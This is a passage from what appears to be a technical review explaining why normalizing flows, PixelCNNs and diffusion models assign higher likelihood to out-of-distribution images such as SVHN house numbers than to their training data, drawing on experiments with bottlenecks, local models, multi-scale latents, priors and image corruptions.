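| Horizontal | Most prediction from neighbours | MNIST still higher on average, but by less | SVHN still higher on average, but by less |
| Cycle | Most prediction from neighbours, and some co-adaptation | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |

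The other intervention kept the masks unchanged and restricted the network that computes s and t. The researchers inserted a bottleneck in the middle of the network, which compresses the data to l numbers before expanding it again. With a small l, the network cannot copy its input to its output pixel by pixel. For FashionMNIST, they tried l = 100, 50 and 10. Clothing scored above digits with all three, and the scores overlapped less at 50 and 10 than at 100. For CelebA, they tried l = 150, 80 and 30. Smaller bottlenecks improved the ranking of the faces, but SVHN still scored slightly higher.

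The bottleneck also made the flows fit their training data much worse. On the grey images, the plotted log-likelihoods range from about −3,000 to −750 for the ordinary flow, but from about −12,000 to −3,000 for the flows with a bottleneck. When a reviewer raised this, Kirichenko and colleagues replied that the relative ranking of the datasets mattered for their question. The poorer fit doesn't invalidate the ranking, but the cause of the ranking is less certain, because a bottleneck damages every kind of prediction and detection can improve in a poorer model for other reasons. For instance, Montazeran and Köthe found that Glow separated CIFAR-10 from traffic signs slightly better early in training.

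The layer outputs give more specific support. When the flow with l = 10 received a digit, its middle layers could no longer predict the hidden pixels accurately, and the values of s and t resembled items of clothing. The network had become specific to its training data, and the digits' likelihood fell, as the account predicts. On CelebA, though, none of the modifications gave the faces a clearly higher likelihood than SVHN images, so either they did not block the two mechanisms completely or something else also contributes.

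### A model limited to nearby pixels

Building a model that can use only local detail is a more direct way to find out how much that detail contributes. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) did this with a PixelCNN in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. An ordinary PixelCNN can draw on earlier pixels from a large part of the image when it predicts each pixel. Their local version uses only 24 pixels, the seven nearest in each of the three rows above and the three to the left in the same row. Its samples have plausible textures but no recognisable objects.

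The table gives the BPD of the two models. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Trained on | Images scored | Full PixelCNN | Local PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

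The local model shows the reversal just as strongly as the full one. Using the wider image lowers the BPD on CIFAR-10 by 0.13, or about 400 bits per image, but does not lower it on SVHN. A detector needs this kind of information, but SVHN has an advantage of about 3,000 bits under the full model, so the 400 bits barely affect the ranking.

When Zhang and colleagues restricted the model to the four nearest earlier pixels, it still assigned higher likelihood to MNIST (1.54 BPD) than to FashionMNIST (3.17 BPD). With 60 pixels, FashionMNIST improved to 2.88. MNIST reached its best value, 1.48, with 12 pixels and then worsened to 1.51. Zhang and colleagues take this decline as a sign that fitting long-range structure harms performance on other datasets. This part of their argument is weaker, because the decline is only about 24 bits per image and did not appear in the same experiment on colour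 images.

They then scored each image by the full model's log-likelihood minus the local model's. This raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.074 to 1.000 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. The full model had therefore learned something specific to its training data, but local detail's contribution to the likelihood had hidden it.

Local detail learned from one dataset can also be useful on another. A local model trained only on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs compressed full-size ImageNet photographs to 3.24 BPD, compared with 3.51 for FLIF, a conventional lossless image format. There is similar evidence for flows. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020) reports a correlation above 0.95 between the likelihoods of local Glow networks and those of the full Glow.

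### How far the account extends

The PixelCNN results support the claim about local detail but weaken the claim that coupling layers cause the reversal. A PixelCNN has no coupling layers, no masks that alternate between halves of the image, and no co-adaptation between layers. *Autoregressive Models* (2019) nevertheless reports that PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, had 2.92 BPD on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on SVHN after training on CIFAR-10. All-black images had 0.008 BPD, about 25 bits for a whole 32×32 image.

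Several NeurIPS reviewers thought some of the paper's conclusions were too general. One reviewer observed that variational autoencoders also show the reversal, even though they compress the whole image into a narrow code, much like the bottleneck that was supposed to help. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance and asked for a clear statement that the paper was about one type of flow. Kirichenko and colleagues agreed and added the restriction to the abstract. In the published version, they only hypothesize that the conclusions extend to other flows.

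Another reviewer proposed probabilistic circuits as a counterexample. These models build a distribution from weighted sums and products of simpler ones. They also learn from pixels by maximum likelihood, yet they had seemed to detect OOD images well. The reviewer cited *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (2018), in which the likelihood of a circuit trained on MNIST separated MNIST from SVHN and from Semeion, another set of handwritten digits. But flows trained on MNIST also detect images of clothing as OOD almost perfectly, so this result doesn't show that circuits avoid the reversal.

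Later work also casts doubt on whether circuits are robust in general. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) trained a circuit to classify SVHN digits and used its classification uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of SVHN images, the circuit rejected only 24% of images from LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs. They measured classification uncertainty, not image likelihood, so it remains open whether circuits show the likelihood reversal.

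The most critical reviewer objected to the claim that flows fail to learn content, because their samples contain faces, digits and clothes. The reviewer roughly estimated that an image's content might account for 20 bits and its pixel values for 20,000, so small variations in local statistics could outweigh the content even in a flow that had learned it correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues replied that flows probably do learn something about content, but that it has little effect on the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues' subtraction later supported this weaker claim. Kirichenko and colleagues also acknowledge in the published paper that nobody had thoroughly studied how flows produce realistic samples, or how far they memorise training images to do so.

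The same reviewer doubted that visualizations of the first two or three layers could explain a whole flow, since deeper layers perform more complex, longer-range operations. The first layers might determine the likelihood if they dominated the volume term. Kirichenko and colleagues measured each layer's contribution and found that the contributions were fairly even across layers on average, although the scales varied more in the first few layers than in later ones.

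## The multi-scale account: fine-scale latents near zero

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the reversal to the way coupling layers predict pixels. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, also from 2020, Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues give a related account of how much each level of a multi-scale flow contributes to the likelihood. They argue that convolutional networks learn much the same low-level features from any collection of natural images, and that these features dominate the likelihood. They mean features that a network can compute in a few steps, which are local in a convolutional network.

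In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues attributed to this paper the more specific claim that the latents set aside at the first levels cluster sharply around zero, which inflates the likelihood. The general argument is much better supported than this claim.

### Features that all photographs share

Schirrmeister and colleagues first tested how well a crude statistic predicted Glow's likelihoods. For each pixel, they took the difference between its value and the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood. They sorted the differences into 100 bins, used the frequency of each bin as a probability, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. This sum is not a proper likelihood, but it ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in a similar order to Glow. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.83 whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or Tiny Images. In all three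 datasets the differences centred on zero, and SVHN had the sharpest peak there because its images are the smoothest.

Another experiment separated the content of an image from its local statistics. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The experiment combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a person, the mixture looks much more like the image that supplied the phases. But its likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with that of the other image.

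The training data made little difference to the ranking. Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of networks. A Glow trained on Tiny Images reached 3.41 BPD on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.40 for one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Tiny Images includes the CIFAR-10 photographs, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

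Further training on CIFAR-10 improved the Tiny Images model to 3.36 BPD, a gain of about 0.05 BPD, or 150 bits per image. SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 in the original Glow experiment was about 3,300 bits per image, so the gain from learning what is specific to CIFAR-10 is far too small to rank CIFAR-10 above SVHN.

The researchers also replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. After training on FashionMNIST, this network had an AUROC of 0.81 against MNIST, while the convolutional Glow had 0.15. It fitted FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 BPD instead of 2.9, and had only a quarter as many steps per level. As with Kirichenko and colleagues' bottleneck, the change in ranking is evidence that the architecture plays a role, but the poorer fit makes the exact cause uncertain.

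### Likelihood by level

Glow's likelihood splits exactly into one contribution per level, because each level has its own latents and its own volume term:

contribution of level i = log p(zᵢ) + log |det(dyᵢ/dhᵢ₋₁)|

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the array that enters the level, yᵢ is the output of the level's last step, and zᵢ is the part of yᵢ that the flow sets aside as latents. At the final level, zᵢ is all of yᵢ.

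To see what the levels encode, Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped latents between a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number, then ran the flow backwards. The class of the resulting image depended entirely on the third-level latents. They also held the third-level latents fixed and adjusted the others to maximize the likelihood, which preserved the overall shape but blurred away the fine structure.

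They then compared Glow networks trained on different datasets. The full likelihoods were almost perfectly correlated across networks, with a mean correlation of 0.99, but the third level's contributions were only weakly correlated, with a mean of 0.26. The first two levels' contributions also varied much more from image to image, so they largely determined the total.

This suggests using the third level alone to detect OOD images. The paper also tests subtracting the log-likelihood under a Glow trained on Tiny Images, which should cancel the contribution of features common to all photographs. The table gives AUROCs for flows trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

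| OOD images | Full likelihood | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Level 3 only | Full likelihood minus Tiny Images model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 | 0.892 |

For SVHN, the first level alone assigns higher likelihood to the out-of-distribution images than to the in-distribution ones. The third level ranks them correctly, but it has only 768 of the 3,072 latents and contributes little to the total. Both remedies help much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images in both content and texture.

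However, the first level evidently holds some information specific to CIFAR-10, which the larger shared contribution hides. Applying the subtraction to that level alone raised its AUROC against SVHN from 0.070 to 0.846. At the third level, where the shared contribution is smaller, the same subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.836.

The subtraction also depends on using two models of the same kind. Replacing the Tiny Images Glow with a PixelCNN++ trained on the same images gave an AUROC of only 0.166 against SVHN. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute this to PixelCNN++ fitting CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but improving less on SVHN. With PixelCNN++ as both models, the AUROC was 0.944. So "low-level features" are partly a property of the model, since two architectures trained on the same images weight them differently.

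The paper's one test outside ordinary photography used brain scans. The flow was trained on one type of scan, and three other types served as OOD images. The full likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533 and the third level 0.592. Subtracting the Tiny Images model's log-likelihood gave 0.683, and subtracting that of a Glow trained on all four types gave 0.783. The researchers had not expected the third level to do well, because the scans all depict the brain and differ only in how they render it.

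### The claim about latents near zero

Kamkari and colleagues make the more specific claim in an appendix, where they discuss why a flow's own samples score so low. They suggest that the work of Schirrmeister and colleagues "might" explain it, in the following steps:

1. High-frequency features such as sharp edges occur in every natural dataset, and multi-scale flows pick them up.
2. The shallow-scale latents of natural images therefore cluster around zero with a very small variance.
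3. A standard Gaussian has its highest density at zero, so these latents greatly raise the total likelihood.
4. A generated image starts from latents drawn from the standard Gaussian. Running it back through the flow recovers those latents, which have a standard deviation of 1 by design, so its likelihood is lower.

According to the appendix, the inflation occurs "regardless of whether the original datapoint is OOD or not". The claim could therefore explain why generated images score below natural ones, but it can't explain why SVHN scores above CIFAR-10, since both contain natural images. Explaining that reversal would require the latents of house numbers to lie closer to zero than those of the training photographs, a claim that does not appear in the appendix.

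Some of Kamkari and colleagues' results do not fit the claim well, even for generated images. House numbers generated by the SVHN flow score above real CIFAR-10 photographs in 97% of pairs, although under the claim the photographs should score higher because they are natural images. Kamkari and colleagues also point out that the explanation applies to flows and does not explain the low scores of diffusion samples.

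The source they credit does not establish the second step. Schirrmeister and colleagues show that the difference between a pixel and its neighbours is centred on zero, but this is a property of the image before it enters the flow. Their likelihood contributions for each level combine the latent term and the volume term, so a high first-level contribution could come from either. Their experiment adjusting the latents to maximise the likelihood has the same ambiguity. The appendix itself adds an argument about latents, but no measurement of their spread.

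Other papers come closer to measuring this effect. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the means, standard deviations and lengths of a flow's latents, but they combined all levels and used a special kind of Glow. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) reports that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 maps less complex images closer to the centre of its latent space. That would favour simple OOD images over complex ones, whereas the appendix describes an effect common to all natural images. A direct test would compare the spread of the first-level latents for training images, OOD images and generated images in the same flow.

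### How much the latents can add

A short calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, gives an upper limit on how much latents near zero can add to the likelihood. Under a standard Gaussian, the log-density at z is z²/2 nats below its peak. If a latent has mean zero and standard deviation 1, z² averages 1, so the average loss is half a nat. Moving the latent to zero therefore gains at most half a nat on average, or about 0.72 bits.

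Glow sets aside 1,536 latents at its first level. Moving all of them from a spread of 1 to zero would gain 768 nats (about 1,108 bits), or 0.36 BPD over the image's 3,072 values. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment was three times as large, at 1.075 BPD. Even if every latent at every level fell to zero, the gain would be only 0.72 BPD. The calculation applies directly to that experiment because its flows used a Gaussian with zero mean and unit variance.

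The limit matters less for the comparison with generated images. Kamkari and colleagues report AUROCs for this comparison, which reflect the order of the scores but not the distance between them. A shift of 0.36 BPD could push an AUROC close to zero if the scores within each group vary little.

A different difficulty in that case is that training discourages small latents on the training data. Suppose the first-level latents of the training images had a spread of only 0.1. If the flow multiplied them all by 10, the volume term would rise by log 10, or 2.30 nats per latent, and the latent term would fall by only 0.495 nats on average. The net gain of 1.81 nats per latent would improve the BPD by 1.30 for the first level alone, which is far more than the differences between competing flows. Scaling up the latents raises the likelihood until the average of z² reaches 1.

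Glow rescales its channels with learned factors at every step, so training can easily make this improvement. A well-trained flow should therefore give its training images latents with an average square near 1, as generated images have by design. Most of these latents could still lie close to zero if a few were large, but the latent term depends only on the average square, so a peaked distribution would not improve it. So if training images score well above generated ones, most of the difference should come from the volume term. Training does not push the latents of OOD images toward this average, and smooth OOD images may well have smaller latents.

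The limit does not apply to some versions of Glow, because they predict the mean and standard deviation of the first-level latents from the deeper ones instead of using a fixed Gaussian at every level. A small predicted standard deviation allows a very high density. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the peak density is 100 times that of a standard Gaussian, which adds 6.6 bits per latent. In such a flow, latents very close to their predicted means could account for a likelihood gap of any size.

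That gain is equivalent to a volume gain. The flow could subtract the predicted mean, divide by the predicted spread, and compare the result with a standard Gaussian. Dividing by 0.01 stretches the space by a factor of 100, which adds the same 6.6 bits to the volume term. Schirrmeister and colleagues justify leaving the learned predictions out of their own Glow by noting that an ordinary coupling layer can perform the same operation. Their version reached 3.40 BPD on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.39 for the public implementation with learned predictions. The flows of Kamkari and colleagues also used a standard Gaussian for the latents. The limit therefore holds both for the flows in the paper credited in the appendix and for the flows the appendix is meant to explain.

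### Where SVHN gets its advantage

Nalisnick and colleagues measured the latent and volume terms separately in the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as a detector would require. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, enough to outweigh that difference and produce the whole reversal. In this flow, the latents of house numbers are therefore slightly farther from zero on average than those of CIFAR-10 photographs. The measurement covers all the levels at once, so SVHN could still have smaller latents at the first level, offset by larger ones later. But those smaller latents could not be the main source of SVHN's higher likelihood.

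The researchers next tested whether the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihoods by training a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift their inputs but never scale them. The steps that mix the channels can still stretch space, but by the same factor for every image, so the volume term is the same for all images. SVHN still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images. Only the latent term differs between images in this flow, so SVHN's latents must now be smaller than CIFAR-10's.

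SVHN's advantage comes through the volume term in one flow and through the latent term in the other. These results seem to conflict, but the earlier comparison of sky and fur suggests how they could fit together. Suppose typical errors are again 1 grey level in smooth areas and 8 in textured ones, and half the training data is of each kind. A constant-volume flow must use one scale for both. The best single scale makes the average squared latent equal to 1, so the flow divides every error by the root mean square error, √((1² + 8²)/2), or about 5.7.

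| | Smooth area (error 1) | Textured area (error 8) | Advantage of the smooth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer: error divided by | 1 | 8 | 3 bits, from the volume term |
| Ordinary layer: size of latent | 1 | 1 | None from the latent term |
| Constant-volume flow: error divided by | 5.7 | 5.7 | None from the volume term |
| Constant-volume flow: size of latent | 0.18 | 1.40 | 1.4 bits, from the latent term |

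If SVHN had 36 percentage points more of its pixel values in smooth areas than CIFAR-10, the ordinary layer's 3 bits per value would alone produce a gap of about 1.08 BPD, close to the observed gap. In the constant-volume flow, the layer can't raise the likelihood of accurately predicted values by stretching space, so small prediction errors stay small and appear as latents near zero.

The example is only a calculation with invented error sizes, and real flows pass each number through many layers. But it shows that more accurate prediction in smooth areas can affect either term, depending on the architecture. On this account, latents near zero occur because the flow cannot adapt its scale. The example also leads to the prediction that, if CIFAR-10 latents have an average square of 1, a constant-volume flow cannot show a gap of more than 0.72 BPD, because only the latent term can differ between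 datasets.

The reversal can occur even when the coupling layers only compress space. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the original Glow code restricts every coupling scale to less than 1, which keeps the layers' volume contribution below zero for all images. The reversal remained because it depends only on the difference between images, and the layers compress a smooth image less than a textured one.

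In *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a four-level flow on CelebA and scored CIFAR-10 images with it. The latent term was higher for the faces, and adding the volume terms hardly changed the result. This is weak evidence about the reversal, because several ordinary flows also rank these two datasets correctly. Each level of the model also first compresses the image into a short code, which loses some of the fine detail that dominates the likelihood of ordinary flows.

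### Separating the resolutions completely

If the problem comes from how Glow sets latents aside, a model that handles scale differently might avoid it. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Voleti, Oberman and colleagues, 2021) separates coarse and fine content before the flow rather than inside it. It splits each image into local averages and fine detail, scaled so that the split preserves volume and so adds nothing to the likelihood. One flow models the small image of averages, and another models the detail given that image. Repeating the split gives a model with three resolutions. Each flow is continuous, like the probability-flow equation of a diffusion model.

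The table gives the likelihood AUROCs after training on CIFAR-10.

| Model | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Continuous flow, one resolution | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Continuous flow, two resolutions | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Continuous flow, three resolutions | 0.05 | 0.46 |

The explicit separation did not help, but the slight decline from one resolution to three is too small to show that it made the reversal worse, especially since the models with more resolutions also fitted CIFAR-10 less well. Constant images again had the highest likelihoods and random pixels the lowest. In a smooth image, the values that encode fine detail are close to zero before the flow transforms them. A flow that predicts this can assign them a high density, whatever latents it maps them to.

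Voleti and colleagues also cut CIFAR-10 test images into square patches and shuffled them. They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from a classification network and is higher when the sets are less similar. The FID against the training set was 3.15 for intact test images, 33 after shuffling 16×16-pixel patches, and 101 after shuffling 8×8-pixel patches. Yet images with large shuffled patches had nearly the same likelihood as intact ones. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of an object but changes the relation between neighbouring pixels only along the cuts, so this result supports the general argument about low-level features without requiring any particular arrangement of the latents.

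### Removing the levels and changing the prior

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, removed the multi-scale architecture from Glow to study the prior, the density chosen for the latents. With a standard Gaussian prior, their Glow still gave high likelihoods to MNIST after training on part of FashionMNIST, and scored SVHN above the training dataset after training on part of CIFAR-10. A flow can therefore show the reversal without any shallow-scale latents, although multi-scale levels make it easier to see where the likelihood comes from.

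The researchers suspected that the prior didn't match the data. A dataset of trousers and sneakers forms two separate clusters, while a standard Gaussian has a single peak. A continuous map from the prior to the data has to stretch that peak across the gap between the clusters, which can leave high density where there are no training images. They therefore gave the prior two Gaussian peaks, assigned trousers to one and sneakers to the other, and trained the flow with these assignments fixed. For Glow, the peaks were at +50 and −50 along one of the latent's 784 dimensions.

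With this prior, the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits less likely than the clothing. Single-peaked models trained on only one kind of clothing gave the digits 1,792 when trained on trousers and 1,595 when trained on sneakers. Simpler training data therefore accounted for only part of the improvement.

Much of the rest may come from a single latent. A digit that lands midway between the two peaks is 50 units from each, which adds 50²/2, or 1,250 nats, to its negative log-likelihood. If the published values are in nats, the total rise was 1,308. This estimate is not in the paper, but it agrees with two of its findings. The digits' likelihood fell as the peaks were moved farther apart, and a prior with thinner tails had the same effect with the peaks closer together. The new prior appears to work as a classifier along one dimension,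 while the other latents may contribute much the same likelihood for digits as before.

For the harder pair, even a single CIFAR-10 class proved too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. Moving the peaks to +200 and −200 lowered the likelihood of SVHN under Glow only slightly. They thought this was because the images within each cluster were still too diverse.

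Replacing the Gaussian prior with another single-peaked density is even less promising. Using an approximation for constant-volume flows, Nalisnick and colleagues predicted that SVHN would keep its advantage under a Laplace or logistic prior. Their measurements on ordinary flows also suggest this, because SVHN's advantage was in the volume term, and the prior affects the likelihood of a given latent vector only through the latent term.

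## Whether diffusion models share the high-frequency bias

A diffusion model uses one network to process the whole noisy image at every step, and its final noise vector is as large as the image. It has no coupling layers and sets no latents aside. If those two features of flows were the only causes of the reversal, diffusion models would not show it.

Kamkari and colleagues trained diffusion models on the same datasets as their spline flows and computed likelihoods with the probability-flow equation. The diffusion models produced much better images than the flows, but the two had nearly the same likelihood AUROCs on colour images. EMNIST, in the table below, extends MNIST with handwritten letters.

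| Trained on | OOD images | Spline flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.219 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| FashionMNIST | EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| EMNIST | Omniglot | 0.389 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 1.000 |
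| Omniglot | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, found the same reversal with the variational bound. Their model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN. They scored CIFAR-10 training images, so the model usually assigned a lower likelihood to images it was trained on than to SVHN's house numbers.

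Numerical error does not explain the reversal. Kamkari and colleagues normally solved the equation in 25 steps, with 25 random probes to estimate the expansion of space. Using more steps or probes did not change the order of the datasets, and more steps slightly lowered the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST. A different noising process, which adds noise without shrinking the image, gave similar AUROCs (0.088 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.211 for FashionMNIST against MNIST).

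The two kinds of model differ on Omniglot. After training on FashionMNIST, the flow usually gives Omniglot's handwritten characters a higher likelihood than clothing, while the diffusion model gives the clothing a higher likelihood in 95% of pairs. After training on Omniglot, both models give the characters a higher likelihood, so changing the training data reverses the order only for the diffusion model. But with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the diffusion model gives SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood whichever dataset it was trained on.

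It is unclear whether the type of model causes this difference, because Kamkari and colleagues also processed the images differently. They enlarged the greyscale images to 32×32 pixels for the diffusion models but kept them at 28×28 for the flows, and they rescaled the pixel values differently. Enlarging an image softens thin pen strokes, which could change how predictable their edges are.

Kamkari and colleagues attribute the flows' reversal to a fixation on high-frequency features and correlations between pixels, but they only hypothesize that this extends to other models. In their appendix, they state that no existing account conclusively explains the inductive biases of diffusion models. They mention one possible explanation from Goodier and Campbell (2023), that the network prioritizes high-frequency features at the early timesteps, where the noise is weak. OOD images often contain the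 same features.

### What each noise level contributes

The variational bound makes this candidate easier to assess, because it adds up the network's errors at different noise levels. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, use a continuous version of the bound. Apart from a constant and a very small term, it gives each image the following cost, where a higher cost means a lower likelihood:

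cost = ½ ∫ average of |predicted noise − true noise|² dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, or log[a/(1 − a)] in the notation used earlier for the noisy image. Since the integral runs over λ, each doubling of the noise relative to the image has the same weight. The integral depends on how well the network can separate the noise from the image at each noise level.

When the noise is strong, the input is almost all noise, so the network can predict the noise nearly perfectly and the loss is close to zero. When the noise is weak, the network has to distinguish it from the image's own fine detail. Faint noise stands out against a smooth sky but is hard to tell apart from fur.

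The earlier example of sky and fur shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the part of a pixel value that cannot be predicted from its surroundings is typically 1 grey level in the sky and 8 in the fur. If this part is Gaussian and independent for each pixel, the best possible network has an average squared error of v²/(v² + σ²), where v is the size of the unpredictable part and σ is the strength of the noise. An error of 1 means the network can do no better than guess zero.

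| Noise strength (grey levels) | Error in smooth sky | Error in fur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Summed over all noise levels, the sky's loss is lower by log 8, or 3 bits per pixel value. It had the same advantage under the coupling layer in the earlier example. The advantages match because likelihood is a property of the density, so two models that have learned the same density assign the same likelihoods, however they compute them.

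About 2 of the 3 bits come from noise between 1 and 8 grey levels, which is weak on a scale of 0 to 255. Coarse content stays visible under stronger noise, so it affects the bit count at higher noise levels, but it involves far fewer numbers. A 32×32 colour image has only 48 averages over 8×8 blocks, compared with 2,304 differences at the finest scale.

The noise levels that add the most bits to the total may not be the ones that decide the ranking. In the model of Ho and colleagues, more than half of the bits went to a final correction averaging less than one grey level. At such weak noise the network can predict little in any image (first row of the table), so much of the code length is common to all images. In the example, noise below one grey level accounts for only about half a bit of the sky's 3-bit advantage.

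The example shows how low noise levels could produce the reversal, but the published AUROCs use the total likelihood, so they don't show which levels give SVHN its advantage. The model in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) would allow a related test. Like the multi-resolution flows of Voleti and colleagues, it uses a volume-preserving map to split an image into scales, but it models each scale with diffusion. The log-likelihoods of the scales add up to that of the image, so comparing CIFAR-10 and SVHN at each scale would show which scales give SVHN its higher likelihood.

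### Blurred images and cartoons

If fine detail lowers the likelihood, the most likely images should contain very little of it. Karczewski and colleagues searched for such images with a modified diffusion sampler. An ordinary sampler removes some of the predicted noise at each step and adds a little fresh noise. Theirs stops adding fresh noise at a chosen noise level and only removes noise from then on. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce the most probable clean image given the noisy image at that level. For real images it is an approximation, but when they compared its output on CIFAR-10 with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

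The appearance of the images depended on when the sampler stopped adding noise:

- At a high noise level, it produced blank images.
- At a moderate level, it produced cartoon-like drawings.
- At a low level, it produced blurry images.

The models that produced the cartoons and blurry images were trained on photographs, including a collection of faces called FFHQ, and the training data contained no cartoons. The order makes sense because different noise levels determine different features. By the time the noise is weak, the shapes and colours are settled and only fine detail remains random. Removing the randomness at that point leaves out the detail and blurs the image, while removing it earlier also leaves out larger features.

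In a more direct experiment, the researchers blurred photographs of faces and measured their likelihood. They used 192 images at each of seven settings, from no blur to a very strong blur. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the image became when compressed as a PNG. But blurring also makes files smaller, and the sample ranged from sharp photographs to almost featureless ones, so the correlation could be much lower among unblurred photographs.

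These results show that fine detail lowers an image's likelihood, but not that the network has learned the wrong density. Even a perfect model can assign its highest density to images unlike any in the data. For example, if each fine difference in a photograph followed a Gaussian centred on zero, the density would be highest for a completely smooth image, where every difference is zero, even though such an image would practically never occur.

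In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) ran a broader test, applying 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images. They used flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. It mixes an image with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and trains a network to predict the direction from the noise to the image. Following these directions gives a continuous flow with an exact likelihood. The network was a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. UNets are common in diffusion models.

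This model also showed the reversal, with a likelihood AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.179 for CelebA against SVHN. The next table gives its AUROC for intact CIFAR-10 images against corrupted ones.

| Corruption | Likelihood AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 |
| Glass blur | 0.84 |
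| Gaussian noise | 1.00 |

Corruption leaves the objects in these images mostly recognisable, so the likelihoods respond to something other than content. Ordinary blur makes neighbouring pixels more similar in value and raises the likelihood, while noise does the opposite. Unlike ordinary blur, glass blur usually lowers the likelihood. It imitates frosted glass by also moving pixels to random nearby positions, which makes them harder to predict from their neighbours.

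Reducing contrast raised the likelihood about as often as blurring did, even though it shrinks coarse and fine differences in the same proportion. This is a reason not to describe the bias purely in terms of high frequencies. Fine differences may still account for most of the gain because there are so many of them, but this experiment cannot separate their effect from that of coarse differences.

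### A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet

These experiments used small images or convolutional networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests the Diffusion Transformer, a larger model that was trained on ImageNet and generates 256×256-pixel images. It is a latent diffusion model, which means that a separate network first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the diffusion model adds and removes noise on this grid. Instead of a UNet, it uses a transformer, which can relate any part of the grid to any other.

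The paper scores each image by its diffusion loss, the error in denoising it. This loss approximates the variational bound, so a low loss corresponds to a high likelihood. The OOD images came from Describable Textures, which contains patterns such as stripes, and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. The loss failed "catastrophically" on the textures but worked reasonably well on iNaturalist. From the images' content, one would expect the opposite, since ImageNet also contains many photographs of animals.

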